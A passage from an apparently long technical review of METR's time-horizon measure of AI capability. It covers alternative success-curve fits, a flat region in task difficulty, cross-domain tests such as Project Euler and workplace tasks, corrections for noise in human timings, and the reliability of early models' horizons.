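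Barry's result is more plausible, since most of the alternative curves he tried for METR also lengthened recent 80% horizons. But he reported it only in a forum comment, with two charts and little detail about the method. The dispute affects forecasts less than it affects the horizons themselves. In one of Moss's scenarios, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delayed the forecast by less than a year, because both horizons grow at about the same rate.

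### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

Moss kept METR's straight-line link between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and let individual tasks stray from it. Nguyen and Fithian also let the line bend. They replaced log t in the success curve with a function f, which they estimated from the data:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each of the 26 models has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all of them. The function f is a spline that can only rise as tasks get longer, and it converts human time into difficulty for an AI. If METR's assumption were right, f would be a straight line.

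Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions. In the simpler one, the spline fit, tasks that take humans the same time are still equally hard. In the other, the task-difficulty fit, each task has its own difficulty, made up of f(log₂ t), an effect shared by its task family and an effect specific to the task. The sizes of both effects can change with task length. This version also allows runs of the same model on the same task to be correlated. To get a horizon from it, they average over all these effects, so their horizons are marginal in Moss's sense.

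Both versions had lower error than the common-slope logistic on all 12 combinations of score and weighting, in the same cross-validation that favoured a common slope over METR's separate ones. The spline fit uses METR's assumption about tasks of equal length, so replacing the straight line with a curve is enough to improve the predictions.

f is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so the suite's half-hour tasks are hardly any harder for models than its two-minute tasks. Most of the improvement in prediction comes from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 generation. A straight line misses the flat region and so misstates where these models reach 50% success. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models the three curves nearly coincide, so the flat region barely changes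 the horizons that now get the most attention.

A flatter stretch in the line relating human time to AI success changes what a tenfold rise in the horizon means. With a slope of 0.84, the value that Barry's common-slope fit implies for all models, a task ten times longer cuts a model's odds of success to about a seventh. Suppose the line is flatter between 3 and 30 minutes, so that the odds only halve. A model with a three-minute horizon then already passes a third of 30-minute tasks, and it needs to double its odds on each task to reach a 30-minute horizon. The next tenfold rise, to five hours, is outside the flatter stretch. The model now passes about one in eight five-hour tasks and needs to multiply its odds by seven. Both rises look equally large on METR's logarithmic chart.

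In Nguyen and Fithian's fitted probabilities, the step from a model with a four-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon brought a much smaller gain than other steps. This held at every task length they checked, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

METR's horizons partly hide the effect. METR fits a straight line, which turns equal gains in ability into equal multiples of time, so its horizons closely follow Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates. The straight line also means that, for a model in the affected range, the published horizon is not really the length of task that the model passes half the time.

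The two statisticians suggest two checks for expressing ability in an outside unit such as human time. The first is whether the unit predicts which tasks models pass (predictiveness). If it doesn't, two models can have very different horizons and almost the same success rates. The second is whether equal steps in the unit mean equal steps in difficulty all along the scale (comparability). METR's suite does well on predictiveness overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes it fail on comparability.

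It is unclear why difficulty doesn't rise with human time in the flat region. Difficulties vary widely there, so either they are hard to predict or human time is the wrong predictor. Errors in the recorded times would also flatten the line, and Nguyen and Fithian assume the times are sound. There is also no reason for the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay linear beyond 30 hours. If METR adds longer tasks, the line could flatten again or become unusually steep, and a method that assumes a straight line would not reveal it.

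### Predicting human time from AI results

If difficulty and human time rise together, the relationship also works in reverse. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use models' results to estimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. Their method has four steps:

1. They collect results from many models on the 170 tasks of TH1.0 and on four other benchmarks. These are SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (security contests). A model counts as passing a METR task if at least half its runs succeed.
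2. They fit an item response model to all the results together, which gives every task a difficulty on one scale.
3. On the METR tasks, they fit a straight line between this difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Each unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.
4. They use the line to turn the difficulties of the other tasks into human times.

The line in the third step has an R² of 0.81, so difficulty explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. This is good evidence that METR's basic idea works across the whole suite, but weaker evidence that it works among tasks of similar length. That is because TH1.0 tasks range from about a second to many hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate the shortest from the longest.

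Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on two benchmarks with some human timings. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the time the first human team took, though the R² fell to 0.45. They left out tasks that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty reliably. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted the tasks into four bands of length, the predicted times rose from band to band. The method beat two simpler ones, a conversion from the raw success rate and direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The two language models put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but overestimated how long the tasks took.

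Liu and colleagues took the most capable model in each two-month window, converted its ability into human time and found that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025 (TH1.0). Their best model has a horizon of only about two hours, less than half of METR's 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (TH1.0), although they rank that model above Gemini 3 Pro.

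The BRIDGE paper describes its trend as independent confirmation of METR's, but it is only partly independent, because METR's tasks are in the fit and METR's human times are the only ones that set the scale. The other four benchmarks add evidence of their own, and the trends would have been unlikely to agree if task difficulty for models were unrelated to human time. BRIDGE also avoids the cost of timing people, which makes it attractive for tasks too long to time. But any flat region in the METR data also affects BRIDGE's predictions, because those data set its scale. Beyond the longest timed tasks, BRIDGE depends on the same straight line that Nguyen and Fithian question.

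### Where human time predicts less

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, July 2025) suggests, as Ord does, that human time predicts AI difficulty because longer tasks may have more steps that an agent must get right. If so, the link should be weaker where longer tasks don't have more steps.

Before applying the horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, Kwa and Cheng checked whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. They measured how much a model's odds of failure rise when the human time for a task doubles. If the odds rose less than 1.28-fold for more than half the models, they judged a time horizon meaningless for that benchmark and left the benchmark out of the main analysis. The table compares this cut-off with results for several sets of tasks. The figures in the first, fourth and fifth rows are converted from slopes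 or horizons that the sources report.

| Tasks | Measure of length | Rise in the odds of failure when length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Project Euler problems, three strongest models | Time of the five fastest human solvers | 2.3 to 4.1 times |
| METR's suite, average model (TH1.0) | Human time | 1.8 times |
| Kwa and Cheng's cut-off | | 1.28 times |
| Workplace tasks, 41 models together | Time reported by workers | 1.08 times |
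| Video questions, GPT-4o-mini | Length of the relevant footage | 1.04 times |

Human time predicts AI success best in subjects like mathematics and competitive programming. The link was stronger on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own tasks. The same is true of Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with a computer. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, David Holmes and Johannes Schmitt analysed 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations at 50 problems. The strongest models had 50% horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the best horizon doubled about every 75 days between March 2025 and March 2026. That is close to METR's 89 days for models released since 2024 (TH1.1, before the correction of 3 March 2026), though the 75-day estimate rests on only seven models.

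The models also used more tokens (the units of text a model produces) on problems that took people longer, but token use grew more slowly than human time. For GPT-5.4, a problem that took people ten times longer needed only about 4.4 times as many tokens for each correct answer. Holmes and Schmitt suggest several reasons, including that people spend much of their time writing and debugging code, which models do quickly, so a problem can take a person a long time without being hard for a model.

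The absolute horizons depend heavily on whose time counts as human time. Holmes and Schmitt used the five fastest solvers of each problem, which gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of 4.3 hours. Using only the fastest solver gave 2.7 hours, and using the fastest 50 gave 107 hours. The 107-hour figure is certainly too long, because the site starts its clock when it publishes a problem, so slower entries include people who started late. The choice of solvers also changed the ratio between models' horizons. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were level when the fastest solver set the times, but GPT-5.4's horizon was almost three times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's when the fastest 50 did.

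A video's length predicts little about how well models answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Most of the footage in a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR also tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant parts of each video. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the 95% interval included zero.

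Kwa and Cheng think this happens because a question stays about the same size however long the video is, so the number of steps doesn't grow. Video length is also a poor stand-in for human time, because a person can skip through a video to find the answer. The result is a reason not to use length in place of human time, but it is weaker evidence about human time itself, for which they could find no data on these benchmarks.

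The same caution applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model would succeed. This is more troubling for METR because these jobs resemble its own tasks. In January 2026, Kwa wrote in his METR note on limitations that he still didn't know why price didn't predict success.

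Even where task length predicts success within a field, an hour of human work in one field may be far harder for a model than an hour in another. Kwa and Cheng found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its graphical interface than for software and reasoning tasks. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. People do such tasks quickly because they see and move without effort, an ability current models lack. Human time can therefore rank tasks by difficulty only when they need similar skills, but METR's suite mixes security contests, machine learning research and general programming.

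**Saturated benchmarks.** The link between human time and AI difficulty can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kwa and Cheng saw no such change on METR's suite in 2025. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 has a flatter success curve than the 2025 models, with an 80% horizon about ten times shorter than its 50% horizon (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026), compared with four to six times in TH1.0. Failures on easy tasks explain some of this flattening, so it isn't clear that the link is weakening here too, though one would expect it to on a suite that models have nearly saturated.

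### Workplace tasks

The largest dataset outside software has the weakest link between human time and AI success. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks to write more than 12,000 examples of work that people do partly or wholly in text. They had 41 language models attempt them and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience in the job. A response counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. Raters also reported how long the task takes a person.

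On average, the models succeeded 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. The slope differed between job families and was not statistically distinguishable from zero in about half of them. Even the steepest of the remaining slopes implies that the odds of failure are multiplied by about 1.12 each time human time doubles, well below Kwa and Cheng's cut-off.

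Horizons are almost meaningless when the curve is this flat. The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all models together crosses 50% at about 100 hours of human time and 80% at about three seconds. If the models' success rate near 50% rose by seven points, the 50% horizon would grow tenfold, to 1,000 hours. Because the curve is so flat, a rise in success rates of 8 to 10 points a year in their results translated into a doubling time of only 2.7 months for the length of task on which models reach a given success rate. The rise in success rates was rapid, but the doubling time makes the progress look far more dramatic.

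The curve is flat partly because of how they measured the tasks. Raters' reports of task length are much rougher than METR's timed attempts, and errors in human time flatten the curve. One rater's judgment of what a manager would accept is also noisier than automatic scoring. The sample includes only tasks that GPT-4 had judged suitable for help from a language model, which may have removed many long tasks that are hard for models. Mixing occupations is a less likely cause, because the curve stayed at least as flat when they controlled for occupation.

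But such noise would have to be very large to hide a slope as steep as METR's, since the difference is about sevenfold. A more natural explanation is that many workplace texts get longer without getting much harder. A ten-page report takes a person longer to write than a two-page one, but a language model that can write two acceptable pages can often write ten. Debugging a large program is different because one wrong step can make everything after it fail.

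For work like this, Kwa and Cheng advise reporting a plain success rate. Mertens and colleagues give one alongside their doubling time. They found that leading models' success rate on 90-minute text tasks rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

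## How much do errors in the human times matter?

Errors in the human times probably make the newest models' 50% horizons too long, by about a third on one very uncertain estimate, and most models' 80% horizons somewhat too short. METR's confidence intervals don't account for these errors. Alexander Barry, who tested many parts of the calculation for METR in March 2026, was less confident about this part than about any other.

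### How noisy are the times?

People typically make about four attempts at a task. For the 29% of TH1.1 tasks without usable timings, METR's estimate may come from an expert, the length of similar tasks, or the runs its own testers did to check that the task works.

Long tasks matter most for the newest models, and a smaller share of them now have human timings. METR reports that TH1.0 had timings for six of its 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and TH1.1 has them for five of 31. While building TH1.1, METR also changed the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept from TH1.0.

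Barry measured the noise in the timings by comparing different people's successful times on the same task. He assumed that each person's time is the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and that these factors vary as widely on long tasks as on short ones. The data fitted these assumptions reasonably well. He measured the noise in the estimates using tasks that METR had estimated first and timed later, treating the timings as correct.

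He found that 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Combining attempts reduces the noise, and his figures imply that with three successful attempts, 80% of the combined times are within a factor of about 1.8. If a task truly takes an hour, METR's recorded time would usually be between 34 minutes and 1 hour 47 minutes if three people completed it, and between 15 minutes and four hours if METR estimated it.

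The estimates may be less accurate than Barry's note implies. The noise level in the note puts about 70% of estimates within a factor of three of the average timing, but in a forum comment he recalled hearing that the figure was only 60%. He was surprised that critics of time horizons paid so little attention to tasks with estimated times, since these tasks will matter more as tasks get longer and harder to time.

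### What noise does to a horizon

The longest recorded times tend to be overestimates, even if METR is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate how long a task takes. A recorded time of 16 hours could belong to an eight-hour task that METR overestimated or a 32-hour task that it underestimated. The suite has many more tasks of around eight hours than of around 32, so an overestimate is more likely.

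A standard formula shows the size of the effect. Suppose the logarithms of the true times follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors in the recorded logarithms have standard deviation σ. The average true logarithm among tasks with a recorded logarithm w is

μ + b(w − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Suppose the typical task takes one hour and about two-thirds take between ten minutes and six hours, so that τ is 1.8. Barry's σ for estimated tasks is 1.05, which gives a b of about 0.75. A task estimated at 16 hours would then typically take eight.

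A model that passes half of all eight-hour tasks would therefore seem to pass half of all 16-hour tasks, so its estimated 50% horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The estimate for a one-hour horizon would not change, because errors in both directions balance in the middle of the range. A horizon of 7.5 minutes would be estimated at about four minutes. Growth from 7.5 minutes to eight hours is six doublings, but it would be measured as eight, making the estimated doubling time 25% too short.

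This example exaggerates the problem because it assumes that every task's time is as noisy as an estimate. If every task had three successful timings, the doubling time would be only about 6% too short by the same formula. The distortion is greatest for models whose horizons fall among the long tasks, where most of the times are estimates.

Noise also flattens the success curve, which shortens the 80% horizon of nearly every model. If METR lists a four-hour task as taking humans 30 minutes, a model with a two-hour horizon will often fail it, which will look like a surprising failure on an easy task. If METR instead lists a 30-minute task as taking four hours, the model will probably pass it, but that success will affect the 80% horizon less.

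### Two corrections

Barry estimated the effect of errors in the human times in two ways. He first capped human times at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Older models and 80% horizons changed less. He chose eight hours because he thought several tasks really take at least that long.

The cap is a crude test. It can miss errors, such as a recorded time of six hours for a task that really takes two. Barry also expected shorter recorded times to shorten the horizons mechanically, whether or not the original times were wrong.

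His other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds more noise to the data and uses the effect to estimate what would happen if there were none. In his METR note, he applied it in three steps:

1. Multiply each human time by a random factor, using the noise level he had measured for that kind of task. He left the SWAA tasks alone, because METR had timed them differently and they hardly affect the results.
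2. Refit the horizon on 200 such datasets for each of several amounts of added noise, λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much noise as the data already contain.
3. Fit the curve exp(cλ) to the ratio between the noisy and the original horizons, and extend it back to λ = −1, which stands for data without noise.

SIMEX lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026). This implies that doubling the noise lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average (12 hours / 1.57 ≈ 7 hours 38 minutes). But 95% of the simulated results at that noise level ranged from no change to a 150% increase. Reversing a 150% increase is a 60% reduction, so Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

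He repeated the calculation with other success curves, and with only the private tasks. The table shows the corrected horizons of Opus 4.6 (all TH1.1, after the 3 March 2026 correction).

| Success curve | 50% horizon | Change due to SIMEX | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model (METR) | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 1 h 16 min | 5 h 20 min |
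| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 7 h 4 min | −37% | 1 h 25 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | −39% | 1 h 14 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 7 h 51 min | −6% | 1 h 30 min | 5 h 36 min |

The curves' 50% horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the correction and agree much better after it, so noise in the human times may explain part of the disagreement. SIMEX hardly changes the horizon with a common slope, probably because that slope depends on all 20 models, so a few long tasks with wrong times cannot change it much.

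The last column combines two reasonable changes. Each change alone leaves the estimate for Opus 4.6 well inside METR's 95% interval, which starts at 5.3 hours, but together they move it to the edge. Barry's conclusion that reasonable choices generally stay within the intervals is therefore safer for single changes than for combinations.

SIMEX made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5. It consistently raised 80% horizons. Barry suggests the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, but cannot rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

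### When the correction goes too far

Zhao points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that SIMEX assumes classical error, in which the recorded time is the true time plus random noise, as when METR times whoever happens to attempt a task. In Berkson error, the true time is the recorded time plus random noise. This happens when one value stands for a group of tasks whose true lengths vary around it, as with the eight hours that METR assigns to every RE-Bench task.

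If an expert's estimates are sensible best guesses, their errors may be closer to Berkson errors. Tasks estimated at 16 hours would then take about 16 hours on average, and the longest recorded times would not be overestimates. The 50% horizon would need little or no correction, but the 80% horizon would still be too short.

SIMEX corrects for classical and Berkson error in the same way, because the noise it adds is always classical. The results change as this noise increases in either case, so extrapolating back removes too much if the original error was Berkson error. In Zhao's example, which uses his test for how agents fail during a task, SIMEX over-corrects by 5.5% and 9.9% at Barry's two noise levels. The percentages could be different for time horizons.

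This problem is most serious for the longest tasks, where SIMEX has its largest effect and most human times are estimates. But if only 60% of estimates are within a factor of three, Barry's noise level for them is too low and his correction is too small. METR could check which kind of error the estimates have by comparing estimated and measured times on tasks that have both. If the tasks with the longest estimates usually took less time than estimated, at least part of the error would be classical.

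Moss treated the human times as exact in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. A data science undergraduate refitted the model with a layer for measurement error and reported the results in a comment under the post. People's times on the same task had more extreme values than a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) would produce, especially on the slow side. A distribution that allows more extremes predicted held-out timings better than the log-normal, which Barry's SIMEX assumes.

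One very slow attempt could therefore distort a combined time based on two or three people more often than Barry's calculation allows. The student also assumed more noise in METR's estimates, with 80% within a factor of five instead of about three, and found that the results changed little. This is some evidence that the exact noise level is not critical, though it comes from a comment that gives few details.

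### Did METR time the right people?

Besides random noise, the human times could be biased because the people METR timed may be slower or faster than the people readers have in mind. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the sample was small, biased and paid in a way that didn't suit the purpose. The HCAST team collected 563 attempts from 140 engineers, recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. By his count, METR's TH1.0 horizons are based on only about three successful attempts per HCAST task.

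The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for success and another for the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that most people would earn more by working slowly, which would inflate the human times. He also thinks METR cannot calculate proper confidence intervals for these times, because the sample is biased and the same people attempted several tasks.

METR did not comment before his article came out, but its own papers answer some of these points. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, saying their pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Hourly pay gives people little reason to work slowly if they have other tasks waiting, because a new task pays the same hourly rate and offers another chance at a bonus. METR does not say how often people had other tasks available.

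Barry's analysis also partly addresses the objection about confidence intervals. It measures how much the people METR hired differ from one another, but it cannot detect a bias they all share.

Witkin's criticism about expertise is better supported. METR accepts that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, since the people it times are new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on issues from one of METR's own code repositories. On the four issues they could compare, outside contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who took 5 to 20 minutes.

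However, three AI models performed about as well on the repository issues as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' would. One issue required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models almost always failed it. The contractors' times therefore seem to better predict how hard an issue is for AI, though the test was very small. Witkin's warning still applies to anyone who reads a five-hour horizon as five hours of an experienced employee's work.

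### Which errors change the trend?

If experts were five times faster than METR's contractors on tasks of every length, the trend line would move down without changing its slope. Errors change the slope only if their proportional size differs between long and short tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found a clear example of errors in the human times when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators had sorted bugs by estimated fix time. They assigned a human time of 3.9 minutes to the band for fixes under 15 minutes. When METR's contractors tried four of these tasks, their times had a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour band took 132 minutes on average, close to the 120 minutes METR had assigned.

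The annotators' times thus made weak models' horizons much too short but left strong models' horizons roughly correct. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only six-fold on METR's suite (TH1.0). Kwa and colleagues think errors in the annotators' times may explain part of the faster growth on SWE-bench Verified.

METR's own times could have errors of this kind in both directions:

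| Source of error | Times it affects most | Effect on measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, especially in estimates | Longest tasks, which look too long | Too fast |
| People working outside their speciality | Long tasks, which look too long (Witkin) | Too fast |
| Counting only successful attempts | Long tasks, which look too short | Too slow |
| Reading instructions and learning the project | Short tasks, which look too long | Too slow |

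Witkin uses the second row to reject the common reply that METR's errors only change the scale of the chart. He expects specialists to save much more time on long tasks than on very short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time. Suppose he is right, and specialists need a full minute for METR's one-minute tasks but only two hours for its eight-hour tasks. There would then be 6.9 doublings between those tasks instead of 8.9, and the doubling time would be 29% longer. METR's doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (TH1.1, before the correction of 3 March 2026) would become about 169 days. This is a large correction, but much too small to support his conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark.

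The limited evidence on expertise suggests the opposite pattern. On METR's own repository, contractors took 14 to 19 times as long as maintainers on the five-minute issues but less than six times as long on the 20-minute one. They took roughly 65 to 95 minutes longer in every case, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning an unfamiliar project. METR also watched recordings of 50 timed attempts and found that on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If fixed startup time explains most of the gap, using specialists' times would shorten short tasks proportionally more than long ones, and horizons measured in those times would grow faster than METR's.

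Counting only successful attempts has a similar effect. Fewer than half of the human attempts succeed on many of the longer tasks, so the recorded times leave out people who would have needed longer. Kwa and colleagues concluded that they may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

They also checked whether the trend depended on whom they timed. They recalculated it using only people whose skills they were confident in, then only the fastest successful time on each task, and then only the slowest. The results were largely robust to these changes. This makes it less likely that differences among the people in METR's sample distort the trend, but all three versions draw on the same pool of people.

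Random noise in the human times is the error most likely to have affected the recent trend, because it has lengthened the newest horizons and left earlier ones nearly unchanged. With METR's 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 is about 97 days. It rises to about 118 days with the SIMEX estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes (both TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026). If Opus 4.6's horizon were 60% shorter than METR's figure, the largest reduction Barry considers plausible, the doubling time would be about 153 days.

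The effect is smaller over a longer period. Measured from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the doubling time lengthens only from about 138 days to 151 when the SIMEX figure for Opus 4.6 is used.

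## Can the horizons of the earliest language models be trusted?

The earliest horizons are good enough to show that language models before 2023 could complete only very short tasks, but the exact figures depend on a few dozen quiz-like questions and, for one model, on software it could barely use. GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-3.5 (2022) have horizons between two seconds and about a minute, all from TH1.0.

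The earliest models, like the newest ones, strongly affect the slope of the long-run trend. GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for about two-thirds of the spread in release dates among the 12 frontier models in METR's original trend, measured by squared distance from the average date.

### What METR ran on each model

Without the short SWAA tasks, METR had too short a history to fit a reliable trend. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. Only two came from 2023, and the error bars on the trend were very wide. A METR researcher later described an even earlier chart, made from HCAST results for models released within six months of one another. Extrapolating its trend by 12 months gave a horizon with a 95% interval from 30 minutes to two years.

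The 66 SWAA tasks form five families. In three, the model chooses which file probably contains a password, which team should investigate an alert, or how to handle a request. The other two ask for a single missing word of code or the answer to simple arithmetic. The task writers did not look at any model's answers while they worked. They wrote 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person failed.

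The table gives the average success rates of the early models, with GPT-4 for comparison (TH1.0).

| Model tested | Plotted as | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 40% | Not run, scored 0% | Not run, scored 0% |
| davinci-002 | GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 | 98% | 23% | 0% |

GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's agent scaffold, so METR assumed that it would fail every HCAST and RE-Bench task. Kwa and colleagues justify this by noting that davinci-002, a far more capable model, scored zero on the same tasks. They also report that leaving out the assumed failures hardly changes any result. This is plausible, because GPT-2 already fails most questions that take people a few seconds, so its success curve is close to zero at one minute either way.

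OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested two models that the company advertises as equivalent and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If these substitutes are better than the originals, the early horizons are too long and the measured growth is too slow. METR could not check this without access to the originals.

### Horizons that depend on one-step questions

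A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak test takers all score near zero and cannot be separated. HCAST and RE-Bench have this problem with every model before GPT-4. SWAA separates the early models, but its questions each need one answer, while an HCAST task usually requires an agent to run commands, read the results and try again. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the two groups of tasks, which a smooth logistic curve cannot follow.

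The suite also has few tasks between SWAA, which ends at 30 seconds, and HCAST, where most tasks take people more than four minutes. That gap covers three doublings, or about 20 months of progress at 207 days per doubling.

GPT-3.5 passes 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its success rate must drop somewhere in between, but the data hardly show where. SWAA alone can't locate the horizon, because the estimate depends on the slope β. If the model passes 95% of five-second tasks, its horizon would be about 40 seconds with a slope of 1.44 (the value for davinci-002 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*), about 95 seconds with a slope of 1, and about 11 minutes with a slope of 0.6. Only the failures on HCAST rule out the longest of these.

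METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls to zero on hard tasks, but a random answer to some SWAA questions is right 25% of the time. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results. A rough calculation supports this. If every question had four options, a model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 40%, as GPT-2 did. With a slope of 1.44, correcting for the guesses would cut GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to about one. The true correction is smaller because many of the questions are not multiple choice. The correction would also make growth slightly faster, so METR's simplification does not exaggerate the trend.

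METR staff answered the SWAA questions in a custom web application. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. Contractors on the longer tasks were timed with METR's usual setup. It adds seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, which would be far too much for a question that takes two seconds.

Whether task times include overhead makes a large difference to the shortest horizons. If the SWAA times included ten seconds of overhead, GPT-2's horizon would be 12 seconds, and that change alone would lengthen the 207-day doubling time to about 240 days. METR could instead make the timing consistent by removing the overhead from the longer tasks, which would barely change a horizon of an hour. This second approach fits the idea of human time better, so the inconsistency probably has little effect on the long-run trend, though it matters more for models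 with horizons of a few minutes.

The oldest models have little data. In his reanalysis of repeated runs, Zhao could use 193 to 228 tasks for each TH1.1 model but only 66 to 169 for each TH1.0 model. GPT-2 has the fewest, the 66 SWAA tasks, which come from five task families. Zhao computes intervals by resampling families, and about one in ten of GPT-2's resamples contains only one or two distinct families. He excluded GPT-2's intervals from all his counts because so many of the refits failed.

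GPT-3's substitute, davinci-002, has a different problem. In Zhao's statistical model, the success curve for a whole suite can't be steeper than the curve for a single task. Of the 52 eligible models in the two suites, only davinci-002 has estimates that break this rule, with a slope of 1.44 across the suite and 1.25 within a task. Zhao gives no interval for the difference, so it could be due to chance. Guessing could also produce it. A lucky guess often fails to repeat, so two runs of the same task would both succeed less often than Zhao's statistical model predicts.

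### Models that were not built to use tools

Davinci-002 is a text-completion model. It continues whatever text it receives, and OpenAI did not train it to act as an agent. This is only a small handicap on SWAA, where METR used a simple prompt with a few worked examples, a format that suits such models. METR developed the prompt on a separate set of questions rather than tuning it to the test.

On the longer tasks, both substitutes ran in the same basic scaffold as most later models. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which davinci-002 still got the command format wrong after a reminder. It wrote ordinary commands, such as one to create an empty file, without the angle brackets that mark a command for the scaffold. A model that does this will fail a task even if it could otherwise solve it.

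METR put more work into some later models. Its engineers spent two to three weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to get good performance from them, while most other models ran with at most minor changes to the standard scaffold. Because o1 seemed to struggle as an agent, METR gave it a scaffold called Triframe. Triframe has the model write a plan, propose six possible commands and score each one twice, then runs the command with the best average score.

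Kwa and colleagues list better tool use among the main reasons that horizons have grown, so part of the early rise comes from models learning to operate the software as well as solving harder problems. That is real progress if the horizon is meant to describe what an agent could do at the time, but the early horizons are too short if they are meant to describe how hard a problem the model could solve.

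The effect on GPT-3 is probably small. With a slope of 1.44, a model that passes 65% of five-second tasks has a horizon of about eight seconds. Its curve predicts that it would pass about 5% of one-minute tasks and less than 1% of four-minute tasks, so perfect tool use would add few successes. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2's filled-in failures.

A better scaffold could raise GPT-3.5's horizon the most, because that horizon is close to the length of the shortest HCAST tasks. But GPT-3.5's release date is closer to the average, so it has less influence on the slope. Even if a better scaffold had raised its horizon from about 40 seconds to 5.4 minutes, the same as the first GPT-4 (TH1.0), the doubling time would lengthen by only about 11 days.

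METR has since tested newer models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. Because METR's intervals are so wide, that result rules out only large effects. The forum critics who asked for a bigger benchmark in April 2026 had also argued that METR's chart underestimated the best systems because METR did not test models in these agents. They corrected the post after learning that it had. METR now lists both agents among the scaffolds it can choose for a new model.

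These comparisons are reassuring for models that already use tools well, but they provide little evidence about davinci-002. Two scaffolds can give the same result for Claude Opus 4.5 and very different results for a model that can't reliably write a command in the right format.

### Starting the trend at GPT-4

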